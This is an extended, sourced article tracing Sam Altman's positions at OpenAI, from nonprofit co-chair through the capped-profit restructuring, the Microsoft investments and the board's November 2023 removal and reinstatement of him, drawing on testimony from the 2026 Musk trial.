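# Sam Altman's posts at OpenAI, from co-chair in 2015 to chief executive today

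## Co-chair of a nonprofit, and the move to chief executive, 2015 to 2019

Sam Altman, an American entrepreneur and investor, helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a nonprofit research laboratory in December 2015. He was at first its co-chair with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who left in February 2018. In the nonprofit years, a majority of the directors could have dismissed Altman at any time, and he owned no part of OpenAI because it had no shares. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced a profit-making arm with Altman as chief executive. He has held that post since, except for a few days in November 2023 when the board removed him. He also lost his board seat then and regained it in March 2024.

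A nonprofit's board of directors has final authority over the organisation. The board hires whoever runs it, approves large decisions and is responsible for making sure the money is used for its charitable purpose. A chair leads the board and its meetings and may have no part in the daily work. A chief executive runs the organisation day to day and reports to the board, often while also sitting on it.

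OpenAI's formal offices did not match its public titles. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the bylaws in force from 4 January 2016. They provide for a president, a secretary and a treasurer, but do not mention a chair. The president is the chief executive and also presides at board meetings. The form lists Chris Clark, OpenAI's chief operating officer, as president, and Altman and Musk only as directors. The board could create other offices, but "co-chair" looks like a title for the public.

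Under the same bylaws, the directors were also the nonprofit's legal members, and the members could remove any director by majority vote, with or without cause. The form lists three directors, Clark, Musk and Altman, so any two of them could have removed the third.

### The launch and the billion dollars

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a research organisation "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, became research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. Altman, Musk, Brockman and a few other donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

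Musk suggested the figure. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to an account OpenAI (2024) published that March, days after Musk sued. In an email OpenAI released with the account, Musk urged a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give.

OpenAI received $130.5 million in contributions from 2016 to 2019, about 13 per cent of the pledge. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018 and $33.6 million in 2019. OpenAI says Musk gave under $45 million. Musk testified in 2026 to roughly $38 million in donations and rent, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman told the same jury that he had given $3.75 million at the start, and later gave employees "a multiple of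 that" in equity interests he held.

Three weeks before the launch, on 20 November 2015, Altman had emailed Musk a plan for the board. OpenAI (2024) released the exchange in December 2024. Musk, Altman and Sutskever would be directors of the nonprofit, provisionally called "YC AI", and would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk replied within the hour that he wanted the laboratory to be independent of Altman's investment firm, and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better.

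The bylaws of January 2016 do not include the safety rule. They give the board control over everything the nonprofit does, so the board could have stopped a release, but they do not require anyone to ask the board first. The 2017 registration also does not list Sutskever as a director.

### A second job

Altman's main job in these years was president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests small sums in many start-ups. OpenAI paid him nothing through 2018, according to its tax returns. In *YC Changes*, a post about the firm's plans for 2017, Altman listed OpenAI as one of four groups that YC's research arm was supporting and said he would teach the firm's new online course. By March 2019, YC had funded more than 200 companies in its latest batch alone (Y Combinator, 2019).

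All this suggests that being co-chair took a modest share of Altman's time at first, but that share grew. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that Altman was working on a fundraising structure for OpenAI, and that December Altman told Musk he was negotiating to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. Both are an executive's work. Paul Graham, YC's co-founder, later described Altman as having run both YC and OpenAI for several years.

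### The fight over a for-profit, 2017 and 2018

Most of the documents on this dispute come from OpenAI, which published them in December 2024 to rebut Musk's lawsuit and redacted some passages. OpenAI chose which documents to release, though at least one of them reflects badly on Altman.

OpenAI's leaders began to reconsider its nonprofit form because they needed more money. Its research was consuming far more computing power than its founders had foreseen. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that they could probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work better than people, with less than $10 billion of hardware, which was still far more than donors were giving. The next day Brockman reported that Musk now doubted the nonprofit form, and that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat leading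 players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

The founders agreed on having a for-profit company but disagreed over who would control it. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, wrote in a text message of 4 September that he wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares. In an email of 13 September, Musk proposed a board to which he would appoint four directors, with Sutskever, Brockman and Altman holding three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", and his share of the votes would then fall to a quarter as the board grew to sixteen. But each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so his four appointees could have blocked the expansion that was supposed to reduce his share. Two days later his wealth manager registered a company, Open Artificial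 Intelligence Technologies, Inc., to house the business.

Musk also said he needed to be chief executive. Fortune (2026), covering the trial of Musk's lawsuit, reported that he and Altman had both competed for the job. According to Brockman's testimony, reported in TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, Musk gave each of his co-founders a Tesla Model 3 around the time of a late-August meeting about control, which Brockman saw as an attempt to win their favor.

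On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he now intended. They told Altman that "we haven't been able to fully trust your judgments throughout this process". They said they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

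The email as a whole is more favorable to Altman than those lines suggest. Its two writers also credited him with answers that had proved "deep and correct", and with standing up to Musk over long-term control when they had been ready to let the question go. They blamed their own silence partly on the prospect of financial return. Still, the two people who worked most closely on the project had put their doubt about his motives in writing six years before the board removed him.

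Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said the others could either go off on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Altman wrote back that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. According to OpenAI's account of March 2024, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs while Musk withheld his money.

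At the trial, Altman testified that Musk had at one point suggested taking a 90 per cent stake, California Insider reported, while Musk said he had proposed an initial majority that later investment would dilute. The published emails fit Musk's description better, at least for September 2017, though a higher figure could have come up in conversation. Sutskever told the jury that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the "Honest Thoughts" email, which OpenAI itself had published seventeen months earlier, to suggest that Altman had a "fixation" with being chief executive.

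Musk next proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The others refused, and he left in February.

OpenAI has given two explanations for Musk's departure. On 20 February 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that he was leaving the board to avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work, and that he would continue to donate and advise. In 2024, when Musk was suing it, OpenAI wrote that he had left after failing to get majority ownership and full control. The two explanations are compatible, since he told OpenAI's staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. But the 2018 announcement did not mention that the two co-chairs had been rivals for control.

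### Leaving Y Combinator

Altman gave up the presidency of YC on 8 March 2019, three days before OpenAI named him chief executive. YC's announcement that day, as quoted in People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator’s President Sam Altman to step down*, said he was "transitioning to Chairman of YC" so that he could spend more time on OpenAI. Somerville (2019) also reported the chairmanship for Reuters, in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*. But when Altman (2019) introduced his successor, Geoff Ralston, on 20 May, he described his future role as advisor. A later copy of the March announcement does not mention him.

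Graham explained in 2024 that his wife and fellow YC founder, Jessica Livingston, spoke to Altman when OpenAI announced that it would have a for-profit subsidiary with him as chief executive. She told him that YC would need someone else if he meant to work full-time on OpenAI, and he agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote. But YC's announcement came before OpenAI's public one, so Graham may have meant that Altman had told them privately.

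In April 2026 the New Yorker published a different account by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, as part of a long investigation of Altman's trustworthiness. The technology blog Daring Fireball quotes it at length in *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026). Farrow and Marantz write that by 2018 several YC partners were frustrated enough with Altman to complain to Graham, who afterwards told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. They report that Graham was clear in private that the partners' mistrust was the reason for Altman's departure, and that he told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Their account draws on interviews with several YC founders and partners and on material from the time. They also found that a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission still listed Altman as YC's chairman in 2021.

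Altman told them that he did not resist leaving, and he has maintained, in public and in depositions, that YC never fired him. He said he learned of the 2021 filing only much later. Graham again denied removing him and explained the remark about lying. He said that after Altman resigned, a partner told him some partners had been unhappy. Graham replied that Altman had assured him they were all happy, "so he was either out of touch or lying to us".

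Graham is the best witness to what he and Livingston did, and a forced choice between two jobs is enough to explain Altman's departure. But Graham concedes in his reply that some partners were unhappy with how Altman ran the firm, and Daring Fireball points out that Graham has defended how Altman left without vouching for his honesty. The discontent seems well established, but whether it caused the departure is disputed. The two accounts differ little, because Graham told the New Yorker that he and Livingston had no legal power to fire anyone and could only apply "moral pressure".

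### When he became chief executive

Altman's position as chief executive became public on 11 March 2019. In announcing its new capped-profit company that day, OpenAI (2019) listed him as "CEO" among the nonprofit's directors, without saying when or by what vote he had got the job. VentureBeat reported that he would serve as chief executive of the new company. Its earlier story on his departure from Y Combinator had still called him OpenAI's co-chair.

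Altman may have legally become the nonprofit's chief executive a year or so before anyone announced it. The tax returns list him as "Director" for 2016 and 2017 and "Dir/President" for 2018, and under the 2016 bylaws the president was the chief executive. However, OpenAI didn't file the 2018 return until 15 November 2019, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, and whoever prepared it may have used the title he held by then. But the bylaws required the nonprofit to have a president, and Clark, who was president in the 2017 registration, had left the board by February 2018 and appears in the 2018 return as operating chief and secretary. An appointment during 2018 seems plausible to me, but the returns don't show which month.

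 A presidency beginning at some point in 2018 is plausible, then, but unproven.

It is also unclear who chaired the board for about a year after Musk left. OpenAI's February 2018 announcement lists four remaining directors (Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Holden Karnofsky) but does not identify a chair. The tax returns for 2018 and 2019 list nobody with that title. Brockman was chairman by 11 March 2019, so Altman did not chair the board that supervised him when he became chief executive.

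That board now had eight members. Three worked for the company (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever), and five were outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Karnofsky, Hoffman, Zilis and Tasha McCauley). The tax return for 2019 lists Sue Yoon as a director and omits Zilis. If the removal rules of 2016 still applied, the five outsiders had enough votes to dismiss Altman.

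## The capped-profit company and the Microsoft deals, 2019 to 2023

As chief executive, Altman needed far more money than OpenAI's donors had given. In March 2019 OpenAI said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. A nonprofit has no shares, so it cannot offer investors a return or recruit employees with a stake, as start-ups do. An ordinary company can do both, but its directors answer to shareholders. OpenAI said it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance, so it designed a "capped-profit" company.

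The new business, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners receive a share of the profits but have little say in management. The nonprofit was the general partner, so its board controlled the business. The investors and employees were the limited partners. The first investors included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. OpenAI LP employed around 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff.

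### The profit cap

First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would therefore receive money from their stakes only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments ever made. When OpenAI announced the plan, TechCrunch calculated that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If that stake grew to $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

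OpenAI negotiated the cap on returns separately with each investor and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the limit of 100 times the amount invested did not apply to it.

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, thought the cap on Microsoft's profit from OpenAI was too high to matter much. In an email of 14 July 2019, she wrote that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She added that it was "Sam's call". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling computing power to OpenAI. GeekWire, a technology news site, found the email among more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit.

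### The safeguards, and Altman's decision to hold no equity

OpenAI LP's first legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The board could therefore dismiss Altman for endangering the mission even if he was making money for investors, and the investors had no vote on who ran the company.

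Altman also privately promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would step down if they both asked him to, according to the New Yorker's 2026 investigation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. All three men confirmed the pact, though Brockman called it informal. It gave two of Altman's subordinates a say over his job that the bylaws did not give them, and the board was alarmed when it later found out.

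As a second safeguard, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in OpenAI LP at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

Altman took no direct equity. In June 2023 Fortune (2023) reported that he had made this choice to keep a majority of the board independent of the company. The 2019 rule allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes, but it did not at first prevent him from taking one, since three of the eight directors could have done so. By November 2023 the board had six seats, so only two directors could hold stakes. Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board, and if both held stakes, Altman could not have taken one. That month Fortune (2023) described a stricter rule, under which no director could have a financial interest in OpenAI. Either the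 rule had changed or one of the two descriptions is wrong.

Because Altman had no stake, he could also vote on the conflicts of interest that the rule was meant to control. Having no stake removed one obvious motive for favoring investors, but he was the one raising money from them, and his plans for OpenAI depended on their continued investment.

Altman had a small indirect interest in OpenAI, because he owned part of his former firm, YC, which owned part of OpenAI. In 2023 he called his exposure "immaterial" and joked that he might take a single share so that people would stop asking. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wrote that December that the indirect stake might be worth tens of millions of dollars and that Altman should have disclosed it. Gruber (2026), who quotes Marcus, heard from an unnamed source that YC owned about 0.6 per cent of OpenAI. At the $29 billion valuation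 reported in early 2023, YC's stake would have been worth about $174 million, and only part of that would have been Altman's. Marcus's estimate is therefore plausible, but it depends on a guess about Altman's share of YC.

OpenAI's website called the YC investment Altman's "only interest" in the company. He later said he had also held some equity through a fund run by the investment firm Sequoia and had since sold it, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia*.

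The third safeguard was that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover AGI. The board would determine when OpenAI had reached AGI, according to OpenAI's 2023 public description of its structure, which CryptoNewz quotes. Altman had one vote on that question like any other director, but as chief executive he had a strong reason to avoid a decision that would cut off OpenAI's main funder. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019.

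### The first Microsoft deal, 2019

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, contacted Altman in 2016 to look for a way to work together. In August of that year Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a donation of $50 million in computing over three years, and OpenAI moved from Amazon's cloud service to Microsoft's Azure. A year later Altman asked Nadella for much more computing to train the Dota 2 program, promising "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Microsoft's cloud executives decided that it would cost too much, and OpenAI went to Google.

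Microsoft then changed its mind because it feared Google. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing Google's and Microsoft's ability to train models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott pushed through the investment in OpenAI.

On 22 July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider and its "preferred partner" for selling technology short of AGI. Microsoft (2019) called the arrangement a multiyear partnership to build AI supercomputing technology. The companies did not say in their announcements how much of the investment was computing credit. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that some observers suspected much of it was, but that Brockman said it was cash. The difference mattered less because OpenAI now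 had to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft.

GeekWire found important terms in the court documents that the announcements had left out. Microsoft had an option to invest a second billion. Its approval was also needed for "Major Decisions", such as mergers, changes to OpenAI's structure and payments to partners, because these required the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of it. Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not dismiss Altman.

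This veto was one source of a dispute with Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher who later left to co-found Anthropic. According to the New Yorker, Amodei had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was that OpenAI keep its promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building AGI. Altman agreed, but in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. OpenAI had said publicly three months earlier that it was willing to merge with another organisation to avoid a race. An OpenAI memo from the same month also lists mergers among the decisions that needed approval, which supports Amodei's account of the provision but doesn't show what Altman had told him.

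In *Empire of AI*, her book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao (2025) reports a broader complaint that Microsoft got more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had led Amodei's team to expect. In the chapter *Gods and Demons*, she writes that Amodei saw Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal" as alarming, immoral and more than ordinary corporate manoeuvring.

### The deals of 2021 and 2023

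Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, in 2020. Its next investment, of up to $2 billion, came in March 2021, but the companies did not disclose it until January 2023. While they were negotiating, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". He said he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Two years earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that it was focusing on research rather than commercial products.

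By 2022, Microsoft's next investment in OpenAI depended on sales. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that Altman had told her it was important to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. Microsoft worried about depending on OpenAI. Nadella wrote in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire's report from the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

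On 23 January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft. It said Azure would remain the exclusive cloud provider for its research and products, and that OpenAI would remain a capped-profit company under the nonprofit. OpenAI did not disclose the amount, but the press reported at the time that it was $10 billion, and Nadella confirmed this in court in 2026. The deal brought Microsoft's total investment to about $13 billion.

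Fortune (2023), citing two people familiar with the deal, reported that much of the value was to come as computing on Azure, as in the previous investment. The exact share provided as computing is not public for any of the three deals.

Reports conflict on Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits. About two weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2023), citing the news site Semafor, reported that Microsoft would receive 75 per cent of the profits until it had recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would have a 49 per cent stake, other investors another 49 per cent and the nonprofit 2 per cent. But a person familiar with the final deal said that Microsoft would get nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it was repaid up to a cap. The first report came before the terms were final, so they may have changed.

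The most useful evidence on the cap is a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to the company's board that month. It projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, about seven times as much, which fits Altman's remark about single digits. A footnote showed the figure rising by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it in four years. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the sum as a target. Nadella told the jury that the return could just as easily have been zero.

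Microsoft also gained more access with each deal. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered the trial, Microsoft won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI kept the right to sell its own products.

A 2023 agreement also changed what the AGI exclusion meant in practice. The Charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but the agreement used a financial test, according to a report by The Information quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This definition, which the companies did not publish, made the exclusion a much weaker safeguard, because the board could not use it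 to cut Microsoft off until OpenAI could pay those investors in full.

### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling at least two directors beforehand. The chatbot reached 100 million users within two months. In January 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most OpenAI could serve, and that the company had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. A paid version followed on 1 February at $20 a month. OpenAI's revenue reached $2 billion in 2023, twenty times the target that had preoccupied its staff a year earlier.

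Altman now ran a large consumer business, and governments wanted to hear from him. On 16 May 2023 he testified about AI oversight before a US Senate subcommittee and said he had no equity in OpenAI. That spring he toured 22 countries and met leaders including Rishi Sunak, Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi. He had become the public face of the AI industry, which made him much harder to replace than the head of a research laboratory.

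OpenAI's board shrank as the business grew. In 2019 it had eight directors overseeing a laboratory of about 100 people with no commercial products. By November 2023 it had six, overseeing a company that investors had valued at around $29 billion at the start of the year. If the nonprofit's original rules still applied, any four directors could dismiss Altman without asking investors. Fortune reviewed investment documents from earlier in 2023 and found no sign of a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a particular executive leaves.

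## The board's removal of Altman and his return, November 2023 to March 2024

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. Within five days they agreed to take him back as chief executive, and three of the four gave up their seats.

### The vote

Under the 2016 bylaws, a majority of the board could remove a director by signing a written consent, without holding a meeting or warning anyone.

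At the start of 2023 the nonprofit board had nine members, so a removal took five votes. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year and nobody replaced them, which left six directors and reduced the votes needed to four. The board's announcement of the removal lists four remaining directors besides Altman and Brockman, which is consistent with this count.

Those four were Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Only Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three held no equity in it and could not have removed Altman without Sutskever's vote.

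Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). A year before the vote, the board still had nine members, and the four directors who removed Altman would have been one vote short of a majority.

### From 17 to 22 November

On Friday 17 November 2023, Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula One race, when he joined a video call with the board. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. Altman asked if he could do anything to help. This account comes from Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, as retold in China Entrepreneur magazine's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

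In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that the board had completed a "deliberative review process" and concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and was to remain president, but he resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

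On Saturday 18 November, investors including Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him back, but had then missed the deadline. California Insider reported that documents from the Musk trial show Nadella by then had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house OpenAI's staff in case the talks failed.

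After firing Altman, the directors met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, declined.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati wanted to rehire them both, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Late that night, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there (Fortune, 2023).

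On Monday 20 November, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Fortune reported 700 signatures, probably an early or rounded count, while a fuller count was 745 out of 770 employees, or about 97 per cent. Murati signed first, according to Hao's book, although she had earlier taken complaints about Altman's management to the board.

Sutskever signed too, and publicly apologised for his part in the removal. He later told the jury that he had changed sides to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

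The two sides reached a deal in San Francisco late on Tuesday 21 November, when it was already 22 November on the East Coast, so accounts differ on the date. Altman would return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman would regain his board seat. Altman also accepted an investigation into the events. The new board would have three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Shear, who had been chief executive for two days, said he was "deeply pleased".

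OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November. In messages to staff that OpenAI published that day, Altman and Taylor confirmed the three directors and announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Murati became chief technology officer again. Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever, who would no longer be a director, and that OpenAI had lost no employees.

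### Why four votes were not enough

Altman's removal left a board of four. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still a majority after Sutskever changed sides, so they had the legal power to refuse to take Altman back, but doing so would have left them in control of a company with almost no staff.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible because the company was willing to hire other OpenAI staff along with Altman and Brockman, already supplied OpenAI's computing, and had rights to its technology. Nadella testified that he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and to stop the two men from starting their own company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He said Microsoft would still have had a position in AI if OpenAI had collapsed.

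Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their stakes that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and The Information reported that his removal put the sale at risk. It went ahead after he returned. Toner later said that many employees backed him because they feared retaliation if they did not. The signatures alone therefore don't show how many employees signed out of loyalty.

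Altman's power came from the people who were willing to follow him, not from voting equity, and the board had not prepared for that. Nadella said he had no warning of the firing and could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons. He called it "amateur city". McCauley testified that the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The board had published nothing specific to counter that description.

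Altman's terms also affected who would supervise him afterwards, since he was able to insist that most of the directors who had dismissed him leave. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his testimony that one key condition of his return was replacing the old board with a "stable" one that "would work with me".

### The directors' reasons, and Altman's replies

The board's public explanation stayed vague for months. A memo to staff ruled out "malfeasance", and Shear said that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. In December 2023 the Washington Post reported that complaints about abusive behaviour by Altman had been a major factor in the decision.

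Toner gave the first detailed account in an interview in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, including the plan to release ChatGPT and his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She also said he had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. According to Toner, two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and given the board screenshots and other documents as evidence of lying and manipulation.

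The complaint about the fund matters because Altman's independence rested partly on his having no stake in OpenAI. Owning a fund is different from owning equity in OpenAI and does not by itself show that he profited. But directors who relied on his lack of financial ties had good reason to want to know about the fund.

Taylor and Summers replied for the new board that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Toner's complaint was about what he had told the board before his removal, when neither Taylor nor Summers was a director, so they could not speak about that from experience.

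#### The dossier

In April 2026 the New Yorker's investigation of Altman described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request. The dossier contained internal messages, documents and photographs, and accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying to executives and directors, particularly about safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) also mentions memos by Amodei, who had left OpenAI years before the removal.

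Sutskever testified that his own document was 52 pages long. The New Yorker's higher figure may include material from other people, but no one has publicly explained the difference.

#### The trial

Several of the people involved testified under oath in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

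As an example, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Molo, Musk's lawyer, made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced earlier in the month the board removed Altman.

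Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". Sutskever had approached her with his concerns, and the directors came to see a pattern of problems with Altman's honesty and of resistance to their oversight. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies and repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the board had heard that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. A nonprofit board meets only occasionally and depends on the chief executive for much of its information, so a loss of trust made it hard for the directors to do their job.

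Sutskever confirmed that he had written that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and had accused him of setting executives against one another. He and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

Nadella was more sceptical of the directors and suspected that jealousy or miscommunication had played a part. Bloomberg reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023 and that Sutskever then appealed to other directors, which gives this suspicion some support. But Sutskever had been thinking of removing Altman for at least a year, so the demotion cannot have prompted the idea. Nadella also had no direct knowledge of most of what the directors were complaining about.

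Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and disagreed with the witnesses who had called him deceptive. He attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Two of the witnesses against Altman, Sutskever and Murati, had interests of their own, since both were running rival AI companies by the time of the trial. But Sutskever wrote his document before he had a company to promote, and when he testified he still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which gave him a reason to avoid damaging it. The witnesses also agreed on the main complaint.

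It is well established that several people who worked closely with Altman had stopped trusting what he told them. It is harder to tell which incidents involved lies and which were misunderstandings. The jury did not settle that question, because it rejected Musk's claims as filed too late.

### The Q* theory

On 22 November 2023, as Altman was returning, news reports cited sources inside OpenAI who said that a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") had made a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning, reportedly solving problems at grade-school level. Staff had raised safety concerns about it with the board shortly before the firing. The story led many people to believe that the directors had fired Altman because they feared a powerful new system.

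In her 2024 interview, Toner denied that a technological advance had frightened the board and blamed Altman's dishonesty instead (Fortune, 2024). The law firm that the new board hired to investigate also found that neither safety concerns nor the pace of development had caused the decision to remove him. Toner had voted for his removal, while the new board supported him, so they had little reason to agree on a false account.

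The timing also counts against Q* as the main cause, since Sutskever had been considering the removal for so long. Staff may well have warned the board about the project, and the warning may have added to the directors' unease. But the evidence suggests that the main cause was a dispute over Altman's honesty, which would have existed without Q*.

### The WilmerHale inquiry

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to oversee the investigation that Altman had agreed to. On 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

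OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to the removal. It found that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately described the directors' decision and reasons, but that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. This seems inconsistent with the "deliberative review process" the board described in that statement.

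WilmerHale said that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI's summary does not explain what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust or whether he had lied to them, so it falls well short of clearing him of the accusations.

Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop (2024). He and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, which is a reason to want to see the evidence behind the findings, though it does not make them wrong.

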